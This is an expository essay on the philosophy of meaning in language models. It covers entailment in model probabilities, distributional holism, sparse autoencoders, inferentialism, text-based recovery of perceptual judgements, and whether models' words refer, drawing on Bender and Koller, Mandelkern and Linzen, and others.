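Merrill and colleagues suspected that people are more redundant than Gricean speakers, so they looked for redundancy in books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and answers to questions. They took runs of six consecutive sentences, used two automatic classifiers to find cases where the first five entailed the sixth, and removed the mistakes by hand. The remaining cases made up between 0.24% of runs on Wikipedia and 1.88% in one collection of news. To estimate the rate for a Gricean speaker, they assumed that the speaker could always have said something of the same length that conveyed 10 units of information. The entailed sentence would then be e¹⁰ times less probable than the alternative, so the rate would be below 0.005%. The actual rates were roughly 50 to 400 times as high.

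About 44% of the entailed sentences were repetitions, as when a reviewer insisted that a beer had come with a lemon and not an orange. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. For example, one reviewer listed what was wrong with a bar's oysters and then wrote of being "fairly disappointed" in them.

People might repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. Merrill and colleagues worked out a version of the test that cancels this effect by having the first sentence appear several times, which should restore the original direction. It did not. The test still worked only in reverse, so they turned to explanations. Perhaps the reasons that come first make a conclusion easier to understand, so that its cost depends on what precedes it. If Δ(x, y) is the cost that x saves for y, the score becomes

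score(x, y) = original score + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y)

In the pet example, "I have a dog" originally scored 0.69 more than "I have a pet". If repetition makes both sentences easier to predict by the same amount, the order reverses when "I have a cat" makes "I have a pet" easier to predict by over 0.69 more than it does "I have a dog".

To check this, the researchers placed irrelevant sentences between the reason and the conclusion, as in "Olivia lives in Paris. James lives in Tokyo. Olivia lives in France." The score fell as more of these sentences were added in all the largest models, but the results for smaller models were inconsistent. The researchers call this weak evidence. Irrelevant sentences also change the subject, which could make the conclusion less probable even if explanations played no part.

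The reversal could have a simpler cause in the speaker's rule itself. Truthfulness alone favours entailed sentences. Everyone who can truthfully say "I have a cat" can truthfully add "I have a pet", but only half of them can add "I have a dog". Informativeness favours "I have a dog", because the listener learns something new from it. The number α sets the balance between the two, and in this example "I have a dog" scores (α − 1) × ln 2. With α at 2, this is the 0.69 of the original test. With α at ½, it is −0.35, so the entailed sentence scores higher and the test runs in reverse. Speakers who care only moderately about being informative would therefore produce the reversal without any special role for explanations. Merrill and colleagues write the rule without α, which amounts to setting it to 1, and the two sentences in this example then score the same.

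Neither account explains why the direction varies among constructions, and systematic errors in the models' probabilities could also play a part. The variation makes the result less useful in practice, because anyone using the probabilities to detect entailment would need labelled examples to find out which direction applies to each kind of sentence. Still, the experiments show that a model trained to predict text has information about entailment in its probabilities, which counts against the claim that a model of the distribution of text cannot capture entailment.

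### Information in the probabilities and in the answers

In this test, the researchers supplied the formula and did the subtraction. A model's probabilities could reflect entailment even if the model fails to use them when a user asks whether one sentence follows from another. Wong and colleagues found a similar gap between probabilities and ratings for "many".

When a chatbot is asked directly whether one sentence entails another, its correct answers may come from labelled examples and not from text prediction, because instructions used in post-training can include examples from entailment benchmarks. *Lost in Inference* (2024) recounts how researchers once treated entailment tasks as an important measure of language understanding, and how RTE and MNLI became part of the popular benchmark collections GLUE and SuperGLUE. A model may also say that "Olivia lives in Paris" entails "Paris is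 in France" because the second sentence is true, even though it doesn't follow from the first. Replacing Paris with an invented town would avoid this problem.

Negation provides another check, because adding "not" barely changes the wording but can reverse the answer. Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem*, built two entailment datasets in English, Czech, German and Ukrainian from paired examples that differ in negation. They describe negation as a substantial challenge for language models. A model that relied mainly on which words go together would tend to give the same answer to both members of a pair, so such pairs can show whether a model uses the meaning of "not". Running the probability test and the direct question on the same pairs, in a base model, would show how much of what the model has learned about entailment is reflected in its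 answers.

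## Meaning as relations among words

Entailment is a relation between sentences, which is why text can hold so much evidence of it. Some philosophers think that relations of this general kind, among words or the thoughts they express, make up most or all of meaning. If they are right, distributional models could capture much of what words mean even if, as critics say, they miss truth conditions and reference. These philosophers disagree about which relations matter, with some choosing nearness in use and others the part a word plays in reasoning.

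### Neighbours instead of coordinates

Holism about meaning is the view that an expression means what it does partly because of its relations to many other expressions. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure illustrated a version of it with the French word "mouton", which covers both the animal and its meat. English "sheep" names the same animal but has a different value, because English also has "mutton" for the meat.

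Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, argue that distributional models are holistic in this sense. A model represents "oculist" entirely by how it patterns with other words, such as "eyes" and "fee". On their "differential" view, a word's meaning is its pattern of nearness to other words, not its position in the space. Word2vec starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same text give "oculist" different coordinates, and one developer may choose 100 coordinates where another chooses 300. Which words lie near each other can stay the same despite these differences.

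A word's coordinates are a poor candidate for its meaning because rotating the whole space changes them but not the cosines or straight-line distances between words. Grindrod and colleagues mistakenly include city-block distance, which adds up the differences along each axis, among the measures that rotation preserves. A point one unit along an axis is 1 from the origin by that measure, but 1.41 after a turn of 45 degrees. Lists of nearest neighbours also allow comparisons between spaces with different numbers of dimensions. In 2016 William Hamilton and colleagues built separate spaces for different historical periods and used such lists to check that they had aligned the spaces properly. The neighbours of "awful", for example, should reflect its change from "awe-inspiring" to "terrible".

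All this describes how a model represents meaning. One could accept it and still hold that meanings come from elsewhere and only affect how people distribute words, as the weak form of the distributional hypothesis allows. Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but set it aside because they aim to defend holism against an older objection.

### The instability objection

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed that objection in the 1990s. If the meaning of "know" depends on its relations to all other words, then a person who learns the word "nada" changes the meaning of "know" and of every other word in their vocabulary. No two people have exactly the same vocabulary, so no two people would mean the same thing by any word, and it would be hard to explain how they communicate.

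The holist's natural reply is that meanings only have to be similar. Fodor and Lepore answered that any two things are similar in some respect, so a holist has to say which respects count. If a space of meanings had dimensions such as blueness and height, someone would have to justify treating those properties as basic. Grindrod and colleagues respond that distributional models don't use such properties as dimensions. In a simple model the dimensions are counts of neighbouring words, and in a neural network they usually have no interpretation. Similarity is nearness in the space, and researchers can compare two spaces by comparing the lists of each word's nearest neighbours.

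Neighbour lists might still change wildly with every new text. To test this, the researchers built a table of counts from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans* (about 522,000 words), counting the words within ten places of each target word. They then added a short story of under 1,500 words by Ernest Hemingway and rebuilt the table. On a larger scale, they trained word2vec on 143 million words of Wikipedia, and then on the same articles plus the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, which added 21 million words.

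| Word | Uses in the first corpus | Uses in the added text | Nearest words before | Nearest words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| know | 1,405 | 3 | understand, it, see | the same |
| glass | 2 | 5 | chandeliers, prisms, brocade | saucer, waiter, table |
| atomism | 9 | 662 | hermeneutics, Marxian, literalism | hermeneutics, literalism, dialectical |

All the similarity scores for "know" changed, but only from the third or fourth decimal place, and its nine nearest neighbours kept their order. The neighbours of "glass" changed from words for the furnishings of a grand house to words for things on a café table. The common word "can" kept the same ten neighbours after the encyclopedia was added, though the last two swapped places. Grindrod and colleagues conclude that a word is stable roughly in proportion to how often and how consistently people use it. They consider the remaining instability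 useful, because a model ought to reflect the fact that "glass" has acquired a new use.

The experiment supports them, though it makes the smaller model look more stable than it is. That model uses raw counts, so the same common words dominate every vector, which is presumably why "it" is the second-nearest neighbour of "know". Word2vec also gives somewhat different results on each run, and a second run on the unchanged Wikipedia text would have shown how much of the movement of "atomism" was due to chance.

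A critic can still ask how similar two people's meanings must be for them to understand each other. Grindrod and colleagues suggest that communication may succeed by degrees. If someone says they like peas and is then served marrowfat peas, which they dislike, they have discovered a small difference in what the two people mean by "peas", one that would normally go unnoticed. Alternatively, researchers might measure the required similarity by observing where conversations break down.

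Their reply depends on matching the two lists by spelling. My "know" counts as similar to yours because both lie near "understand", which assumes that my "understand" corresponds to yours. That assumption is reasonable within one community, because people hear the same words from one another. It would be much less secure if two systems shared only the shape of their networks.

### Sparse autoencoders and the parts of meaning

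Recent work on the insides of language models suggests a rival to holism. A single neuron in a large model usually responds to many unrelated things, because the network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions. Researchers untangle these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to copy the language model's internal vectors. It rebuilds each vector x as a sum of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, with strengths f₁, f₂ and so on that are never negative. In simplified form, training minimises

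|x − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises bad copies, and the second penalises using many directions at once, with λ setting the balance. Many of the directions this training produces are easy to interpret. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude. When they pushed the model's internal vectors strongly in that direction, it kept talking about the bridge and described itself as the bridge.

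Perhaps "king" gets its meaning from features such as masculine, royal and leader, and its nearness to "queen" is only a consequence of those features. Context could work by adding and removing features. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the vector for "lion" might lose *ferocious* and gain *cuddly*. On this view, a word's meaning consists of features and need not involve relations to other words.

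In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod argues that the features are not parts of this kind. Being able to rebuild a vector from a set of features is little evidence that they are. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be interchangeable and we could rebuild every word from them, but no column would be a piece of meaning.

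Real features also seem poorly suited to combining into word meanings. In a line from *Moby-Dick*, "Whenever I find myself growing grim about the mouth", four features of a small model were noticeably active on "growing". One responds to forms of "grow", another to words ending in "-ing", and the other two to first-person contexts and verbs involving the body. The "grow" feature was the strongest, at 45% of its maximum against 8% to 15% for the rest, and it alone supplies nearly all of the word's core meaning. A random sample from Gemma 2 2B included features for air conditioning systems, pilot credentials and a keyword in computer code, none of which is a plausible building block for other meanings.

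The training penalty makes this worse. Suppose an autoencoder has separate features for *blue* and *square*, at right angles to each other. A blue square activates both with strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single *blue square* feature pointing halfway between them could represent the same square with strength √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. A large autoencoder can therefore reduce its penalty by learning combinations instead of basic elements. Another known fault is that a feature for women's names can become one for women's names other than "Lily" if "Lily" has its own feature. Newer designs encourage some features to stay general, but Grindrod's sample from one of these still contains items such as metrics of hospital stays.

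Grindrod proposes treating features as extra items in the network, alongside words, since features with related content also lie near one another. However, directions are continuous. There is always a third direction between any two features, so the network would seem to need infinitely many items. Grindrod answers that nothing meaningful should lie halfway between the feature for salt and the one for air conditioning, so the real items are probably countable. This answer relies on intuition and would be more convincing if autoencoders of different sizes found the same features.

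The comparison with strips of paper also understates what features do. Pushing a model along a feature's direction changes its output in a way that fits the feature's label, whereas the columns of a printed word play no part in how people read it. Grindrod grants that this suggests a causal role, though he notes that researchers have to push features far beyond their normal strength. A feature can affect behaviour without being a basic element of meaning, so his case against the parts view still stands. Whether that restores holism depends on whether the remaining relations are the kind required for meaning.

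### Conceptual role

Nearness does not distinguish a word's synonyms from its opposites, or "crocodile" from "animal". Conceptual role theories use a richer set of relations, taking an expression's meaning to be the part it plays in inference and thought. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply this idea to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models*.

Piantadosi and Hill begin by arguing that reference is a bad guide to meaning. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists, and "perpetual motion machine" although none could. "Postage stamp" does refer to real things, but nobody learned the term by surveying them. If a country issued stamps made of clear glass, or stamps larger than a house, we would still recognise them as stamps because people would buy them and attach them to things to have them delivered. The concept of a stamp depends on the concepts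 of payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards became a new form of payment, we knew at once that people could buy stamps with them.

The equation f = m × a relates force, mass and acceleration in a definite way, and a student can reason with it while knowing almost nothing about what force ultimately is. Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference matters for some words, but they regard it as one optional aspect of a concept's role, as colour is. On their account, the word "water" had a meaning before anyone knew water's chemical composition, and the discovery enriched that meaning.

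On this view, inspecting a model's training data or objective cannot settle whether it has meanings. That requires looking at how its internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill expect models to learn some of these relations from text because human concepts produced the text, much as an astronomer can work back from the moon's movements to a theory of gravity because gravity produced the movements. They also cite a result from dynamical systems theory that tracking a single measurement over time can sometimes recover the shape of a system that varies in several dimensions. They use the comparison only to argue that intuition is a poor guide to how much a learner could reconstruct from a limited record, and that the actual amount has to be found by experiment.

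*Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Whether association amounts to inference

"Salt" is associated with "pepper", but "There is salt on the table" does not imply that there is pepper on it. A critic can object that predicting text yields associations of this kind, while conceptual roles need inferences. The objection is strong against word vectors but weaker against language models, because the probabilities these models assign distinguish many entailed sentences from others, and researchers have traced some inferences inside them. Grindrod describes a model continuing "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is". Features for capitals and states became active, then one for Texas, and together these raised the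 probability of "Austin". The model thus used an intermediate conclusion, Texas, that the prompt does not mention.

Better predictions cannot answer the philosopher Robert Brandom's version of the objection. In his theory, inferentialism, the meaning of a sentence depends on what it commits a speaker to and what would entitle them to say it. These are norms, and a description of what speakers tend to infer leaves out the difference between what people do and what is correct. If most people who see a coin land heads five times in a row write that tails is due, a perfect model of their text will predict the same mistake.

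In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa think that Brandom's theory suits language models. Brandom's basic unit is "material" inference, such as the step from "A is an apple" to "A is a fruit", which people accept without supplying the missing premise that all apples are fruit. Language models also learn such inferences from examples of use, without anyone programming rules of logic into them. As for norms, Arai and Tsugawa point to human feedback, in which raters reward some answers and penalise others, much as a community sanctions its members' mistakes.

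This is a partial answer. Base models never receive such feedback, and raters can approve of a false answer because it reads well. Arai and Tsugawa would not call that a defect, because they accept a theory on which truth for a chatbot is whatever emerges from its exchanges with people. A reader who thinks a community can be wrong about apples will consider it a defect. Training on sums or proofs that a program can check comes closer to what Brandom's distinction requires, because the checker rejects a wrong answer even if it is popular.

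Fodor and Lepore raised a separate difficulty about which inferences belong to a word's meaning. Someone may infer from "This is a brown cow" that the animal is dangerous, but that inference rests on a belief about cows, not on the meanings of "brown" and "cow". Arai and Tsugawa reply, following the philosopher W. V. Quine, that nobody has drawn a clean line between truths of meaning and truths of fact. For a language model, "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" are both sentences that people write. The reply is consistent, but it makes every belief about cows part of the meaning of "cow", which strengthens the instability objection.

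They also raise problems with applying inferentialism to language models. Inferentialism works with whole propositions, while networks compute with continuous vectors, and it is unclear how to match the two. Brandom's own version includes what prompts an assertion and what action follows from it, such as seeing a red light and stopping. A model that has only text fits a more extreme version, which Brandom rejects because it excludes perception. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise concludes that even inferentialism has to ground meanings in some interaction with the world, because one thing people do with language is point at an animal and say that it is a cat.

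### How much text records about perception

If perception contributes to the role of words like "red" and "sour", much of that contribution might still reach a model through what people write. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) compared similarity ratings from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with those from people. The people had seen the colours and heard the sounds. The models received text descriptions, such as a colour's hexadecimal code, along with three example ratings to fix the format. The researchers averaged ten ratings for each pair.

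| Judgement | Items | Highest reported correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The pitch and consonant ratings came from new experiments, so they cannot have been in the models' training data. For both, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as one half of the human raters agreed with the other half (0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants). The models also rated tones an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do. When Marjieh and colleagues turned the colour ratings into distances on a map, the result was the familiar colour wheel.

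The correlations were highest for the stimuli that numbers describe best. A hexadecimal code lists amounts of red, green and blue light, so #FF0000 means 255, 0 and 0, and a model could estimate how alike two colours are by comparing these numbers. Tones an octave apart have frequencies in the ratio of 2 to 1, and GPT-4 mentioned octaves and ratios when the researchers asked it to explain its ratings. The correlations were much lower for instruments and flavours, which have only names. The study shows that text contains enough theory about colour and music to reconstruct many perceptual judgements, but it is more doubtful that text contains the quality of a clarinet's sound.

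Marjieh and colleagues also asked people and models to name 330 colour samples from a list of 15 names. Russian has separate basic words for dark blue ("siniy") and light blue ("goluboy"), and GPT-4 divided the blues between them when prompted in Russian. Its most frequent name was "siniy" for 18 samples and "goluboy" for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. In English, GPT-4 overused "turquoise", choosing it for 46 samples, compared with 15 for people.

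*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test, using ratings of about 4,400 ordinary words from two surveys of English speakers, one of 829 people and one of 3,500. Seven of the rated features, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, do not refer to a particular sense or movement. Six concern the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concern parts of the body, such as how much they experience it through actions of the torso. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rated the same words four times each. The researchers changed the instructions to ask what "human beings" experience, because the models kept replying that they had no body.

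For each feature, Xu and colleagues asked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of features on which they found no sign of lower agreement.

| Features | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sensory (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

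This is a lenient standard because individual ratings are noisy. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.36, a rater who always gave the true average would correlate with each of them at √0.36, or 0.6. A model can therefore pass by giving the average opinion, which makes the failures on sensory and motor features more informative than the successes. Sample size probably does not explain the difference between the kinds of feature. Xu and colleagues had 22,730 pairs of people for each feature in the first group and only 105 to 196 for the others, so small discrepancies were easier to detect in the group where the models did best.

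GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text. They improved most over GPT-3.5 and PaLM on the features that people associate most with vision, such as how easy a thing is to picture. How strongly people associate a feature with vision explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains and 26% in Gemini's. But the companies changed many other things between those models, and other results cast doubt on the role of images. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved no more on colour than on pitch or taste. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that GPT-4o, another model trained on images, came no closer to human ratings of how strongly words evoke each sense. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. Much of the apparent benefit of images may come from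 more or better text.

People who have been blind from birth learn colour words mostly from what others say, so they are the closest human comparison to language models. Xu and colleagues cite several studies in which these people represented and responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. Marjieh and colleagues take their own results as further evidence that language alone can teach a great deal about colour. The comparison is limited because most of these studies covered only colour words or words for objects, and because blind people have touch and bodily sensation, which carry some of the same information as sight. Blind people also learn from far less language than GPT-3, whose training text Xu and colleagues estimate would take a person about 20,000 years to read.

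### The distributional paradox

Models without bodies thus reproduce a surprising amount of what people know through their bodies. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen call a general form of this the "distributional paradox". Distributional models capture a wide range of human judgements about meaning even though they leave out perception, action and any way to identify what words refer to, which many theories treat as essential to meaning. Someone who had only word vectors could go from "cat" to "cats" to "felines" and back to "cat" without ever encountering an animal.

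They separate two things that people call meaning. One is the network of memories, sensations and habits that "cat" evokes, which differs from person to person. The other is the pattern of use that a community shares, which lets its members talk to each other. Distributional models capture the shared pattern, and on this view nobody should fault them for failing to model an individual mind, just as a theory of aerodynamics does not have to describe how engineers design aircraft.

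The shared pattern resembles human thought because people have shaped it. Over many generations, forms of speech that were easy to learn and useful to people survived and others disappeared, so language has come to fit human perception and memory. A model that learns the pattern acquires some of that fit indirectly, without senses of its own.

The evolutionary account would explain Xu and colleagues' results on movement if, as they suggest, people write less about what their bodies do than about how things look or feel. It also fits the result on Russian blues, where the model followed the divisions of a particular language. But a simpler explanation covers the same findings. People describe what they perceive, and their descriptions would show that orange lies between red and yellow even if language had never adapted to its speakers. Favouring the evolutionary account would require finding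 perceptual structure in vocabulary or grammar that could not have come from the content of people's descriptions.

### Swapping two colours

Imagine that a model has recovered every similarity among four colours placed evenly around a circle, with cosines as the measure.

| | red | yellow | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| yellow | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| green | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
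| blue | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

If "red" and "green" swap places, the table does not change, because each is the opposite of the other and equally far from yellow and blue. Of the 24 ways of assigning the four names to the four positions, eight give exactly this table. Someone who had only the table could not tell which name belongs to which colour, however accurate the numbers were.

Real colours are less symmetrical, and real text relates them to other things. Pure yellow is lighter than pure blue. Blood is red and grass is green, so swapping "red" with "green" would also require swapping "blood" with "grass", then "wound" with something that stands to "grass" as "wound" does to "blood", and so on through the vocabulary. The correspondence would almost certainly fail somewhere. Such irregularities make it possible to match two networks without shared labels. Piantadosi and Hill mention that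 researchers have aligned word vectors from different languages well enough to translate between them without starting from a dictionary.

Matching words to things requires two networks of relations, though. A person who can see could compare the relations among colour words with the relations among colours and work out which colour is "red". A model trained only on text has the relations among the words but no relations among colours to compare them with.

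More text would not remove the difficulty. Exchanging "cat" and "dog" left every entailment in the pet example intact, and even knowing which sentences are true would not settle what the words refer to. Suppose a tiny language has the name "Tom" for a tomato and "Lim" for a lime, and its speakers write "Tom is red", "Lim is green" and "Tom is not green". Now let "Tom" stand for the lime and "Lim" for the tomato, and let "red" apply to green things and "green" to red things. Every true sentence remains true because the changes cancel out. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a general form of this argument famous. One can reassign what the names stand for in a language of any size and adjust its other words to compensate, without changing whether any sentence is true.

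For Piantadosi and Hill, a model in this position lacks only one aspect of the role of "red". Very little extra information would supply it. On the circle of four colours, identifying red also identifies green as its opposite, and identifying yellow then identifies blue. Piantadosi and Hill cite experiments in which language models needed only a few such examples to align their relations among words with relations in the world. Somebody has to provide those examples, and they are informative because they connect a word to a colour, the kind of connection that causal theories of reference use to explain what "red" stands for.

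## Reference to things outside the text

Relations among words do not determine which colour "red" stands for, and a model trained only on text gets no examples that connect the word with the colour. The best-known case against language models, Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), builds on this gap to argue that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. Unlike the older complaints about word vectors, this argument concerns the training data, so if it is sound, it applies even to a perfect model of the full distribution of text.

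### Bender and Koller's argument

By "form" Bender and Koller mean the observable side of language, such as ink on a page, sounds, or bytes in a file. A communicative intent is what someone wants to convey or bring about by producing the form. If a guest says "It's stuffy in here", the intent may be to get the host to open a window. With E for the set of expressions and I for the set of intents, they define meaning as a relation

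M ⊆ E × I

which is a set of pairs, each consisting of an expression and an intent that it can convey. To understand an expression is to recover the intent from it. Their argument then has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is the relation between expressions and communicative intents.
2. Communicative intents are about things outside language, such as windows.
3. The training data of a language model contain only form.
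4. Nobody can learn a relation between expressions and things outside language from the expressions alone.
5. So a language model cannot learn meaning from its training data.

Bender and Koller illustrate the claim about learning with two imaginary English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. O, a very intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but is good at finding statistical patterns and gradually learns to predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. O handles small talk well. When A describes a new coconut catapult, O can answer that it is a great idea, because B used to respond to A's inventions that way. But when A writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the only material at hand, O has no idea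 what to suggest.

The bear is a poor test of the argument, because O has never encountered bears or sticks and has also read nothing but the chat of two people. In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) remove the second limitation by letting O listen to a transatlantic internet cable for twenty years. O would then have read a great deal about bears and could probably send A some useful advice. Sahlgren and Carlsson concede that O still could not recognise a bear or a stick. The argument has to rest on this inability, because more text would not remove it, whereas more text could enable O to give advice.

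### Kinds of understanding

Sahlgren and Carlsson reject the definition of meaning in the first premise. Suppose someone carrying a heavy load walks towards a door and calls out "Door!" One listener can use the word "door" correctly in sentences. Another can point to the door. A third realises that the person wants it opened. A fourth misreads the request and takes the load, which still meets the person's need. We would say that each of them understood something. Sahlgren and Carlsson think critics go wrong by treating understanding as a single thing that a system has or lacks, which is the fallacy in their title.

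Defining understanding in terms of intents mostly covers the kind shown by the third listener, and the definition gives odd results when applied to every kind. For example, a scripted chatbot that books restaurant tables can sort a waiter's replies into a few categories of intent. By Bender and Koller's standard, it would understand language better than a model that does nearly as well as people at reading comprehension.

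This is a good reply to the claim that language models learn no meaning at all. It is weaker against the narrower claim that text cannot teach anyone to connect "door" with doors, since Sahlgren and Carlsson agree that a purely textual model has knowledge only of the structure of language.

They also reply that intents must affect which forms people produce, or nobody could communicate, and that a learner can observe those effects. The experiments on entailment support this reply, because they found traces in ordinary text of which sentences follow from which. But the effects do not always identify their cause. In the tiny language about a tomato and a lime, two opposite assignments of names to fruit made the same sentences true. So text can rule out many ways of connecting words with things and still leave more than one, and something other than the patterns in the text would have to determine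 which is right.

### Words with a history

The most influential candidate for what makes words refer is their history. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants at a picnic whose trail in the sand happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", while a text message with the same words arrives from Luke, a logic student. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this, but the ants have said nothing about anybody.

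Luke's "Peano" stands for Peano because he picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. His knowledge does not explain the difference. The one sentence he has read about Peano was false, and his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel. If a word stood for whatever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would stand for Gödel.

Philosophers call this view externalism, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. Cappelen and Dever (2021) write in *Making AI Intelligible* that we will not find out what "Paris" is about by examining only the person who says "John is in Paris". In Kripke's picture, someone first attaches a name to a thing, and later speakers borrow the name from earlier ones in a causal chain. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound called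 XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word stood for H₂O here and XYZ there. Putnam also noted that people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms by "elm", partly because they defer to people who can.

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to the premise that training data contain only form. A language model has access only to the form of its training text, but the text is more than form because people wrote it using words that already had referents. If a model trained on Luke's sentence outputs "Peano", its word may refer to Peano for the same reason that Luke's does. Luke has no access to the word's history, and the model doesn't need it either.

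Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, Bender and Koller may be right too, because the two papers answer different questions. Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn how words relate to the world. Mandelkern and Linzen point out in a footnote that they ask only whether the model's words are related to the world in that way. Someone could consistently hold that a chatbot's "elm" refers to elms and that the chatbot has not learned which trees are elms.

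On this view, whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community, which Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have settled. They think membership may require the ability to draw ordinary inferences, but language models are good at exactly these connections between words. A requirement about intentions is more of a problem. Luke does not need to intend "Peano" to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, since that would be Gödel. He may need only a much less demanding intention, perhaps never put into words, to use the name as his community does. Ants have no such intention, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models do.

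The last example is Izzy, an imagined man who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with a text screen as his only contact with the world. He learns to use the screen well and writes things like "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that he can refer to Peano. The case is good evidence that reference does not require perceiving anything outside the text. It is weaker evidence about language models, because we may credit Izzy with reference only because he is a human being who evidently wants things.

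### Borrowing a name

Kripke thought that a borrower must intend to use a name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Grindrod explains this requirement with the example of someone who names a dog after Fidel Castro. The owner has taken the word "Castro" from earlier speakers, but is not talking about the Cuban leader when calling the dog, because the new intention breaks the chain linking the name to him. Gary Ostertag uses the requirement to object to Mandelkern and Linzen's approach, since it is doubtful that a language model can have such an intention.

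Millière and Buckner describe two answers. Steffen Koch holds that a model's design can replace the intention. The intention serves to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, and developers build language models to reproduce earlier patterns of use, so the models preserve this continuity without any mental state. Koch's answer works best when the context makes clear which chain of uses a name belongs to. For example, after several sentences about a dog called Castro, a model will write that Castro barked. The answer works less well when a model treats two people who share a name as one, because its output then continues both patterns of use.

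Jessica Pepp drops the requirement altogether. She cites involuntary uses of names and the case of young children to argue that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on reference. This removes Ostertag's objection, but makes it hard to see why a parrot that picked up "Peano" from its owner would not also refer to Peano. Anyone who finds that absurd will want some further condition, though it need not be an intention.

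Grindrod draws on the work of Gareth Evans, who doubted that Kripke's intention to use a name as others do is enough to fix what it refers to. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo meant to use it as others did but mistakenly applied it to the island, which it now names. Evans later proposed that each name belongs to a naming practice, a body of information about the named thing that circulates in a community. Producers of the practice deal with the thing directly and can add to the information or correct it. Consumers only store the information and use the name. Everyone alive today is a consumer of "Aristotle", yet we all use the name to refer to Aristotle.

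Grindrod argues that a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. It meets the condition that the parrot fails because it has stored the information that belongs to the practice. Given "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", even early models such as BERT could often tell which names stood for a person, a place and an organisation with little special training. Grindrod's account also partly supports the sceptics, because the models could not keep names attached to their bearers if all the producers vanished.

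Evans still required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, a requirement Grindrod leaves out. Its main purpose was to settle which of several practices a word like "Castro" belongs to, and Grindrod suggests that the surrounding text, including what comes later, could settle this instead. Words such as "that" are harder to account for. Philosophers who don't explain their reference by the speaker's intention usually appeal to pointing, tone of voice or what stands out in the scene, and a text-only model has access to none of these.

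Grindrod gets a similar result from Ruth Millikan's theory, which explains meaning by why people keep reproducing a word. "Rain" survives because using it benefits both speakers and hearers, and this gives the word a function that each new use inherits, whatever the speaker has in mind. The function must help explain why the word appears on a given occasion, which it does not when ants trace the letters by chance or when a program prints the word that most often follows the previous one. Grindrod argues that the function does help explain a large language model's output, because the model has picked up the factors that led people to use the word. But the simple program and the large model differ in degree, and Millikan's theory does not specify how many of those factors a system has to pick up.

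### Copies and new names

One can also deny that models are speakers and still hold that their words refer. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines bibliotechnism, the view that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press, with no beliefs, desires or intentions. When an author writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the words have basic meaning and reference. A printed copy has derivative meaning, which it gets from the original, even though the printing press doesn't know who Shakespeare was.

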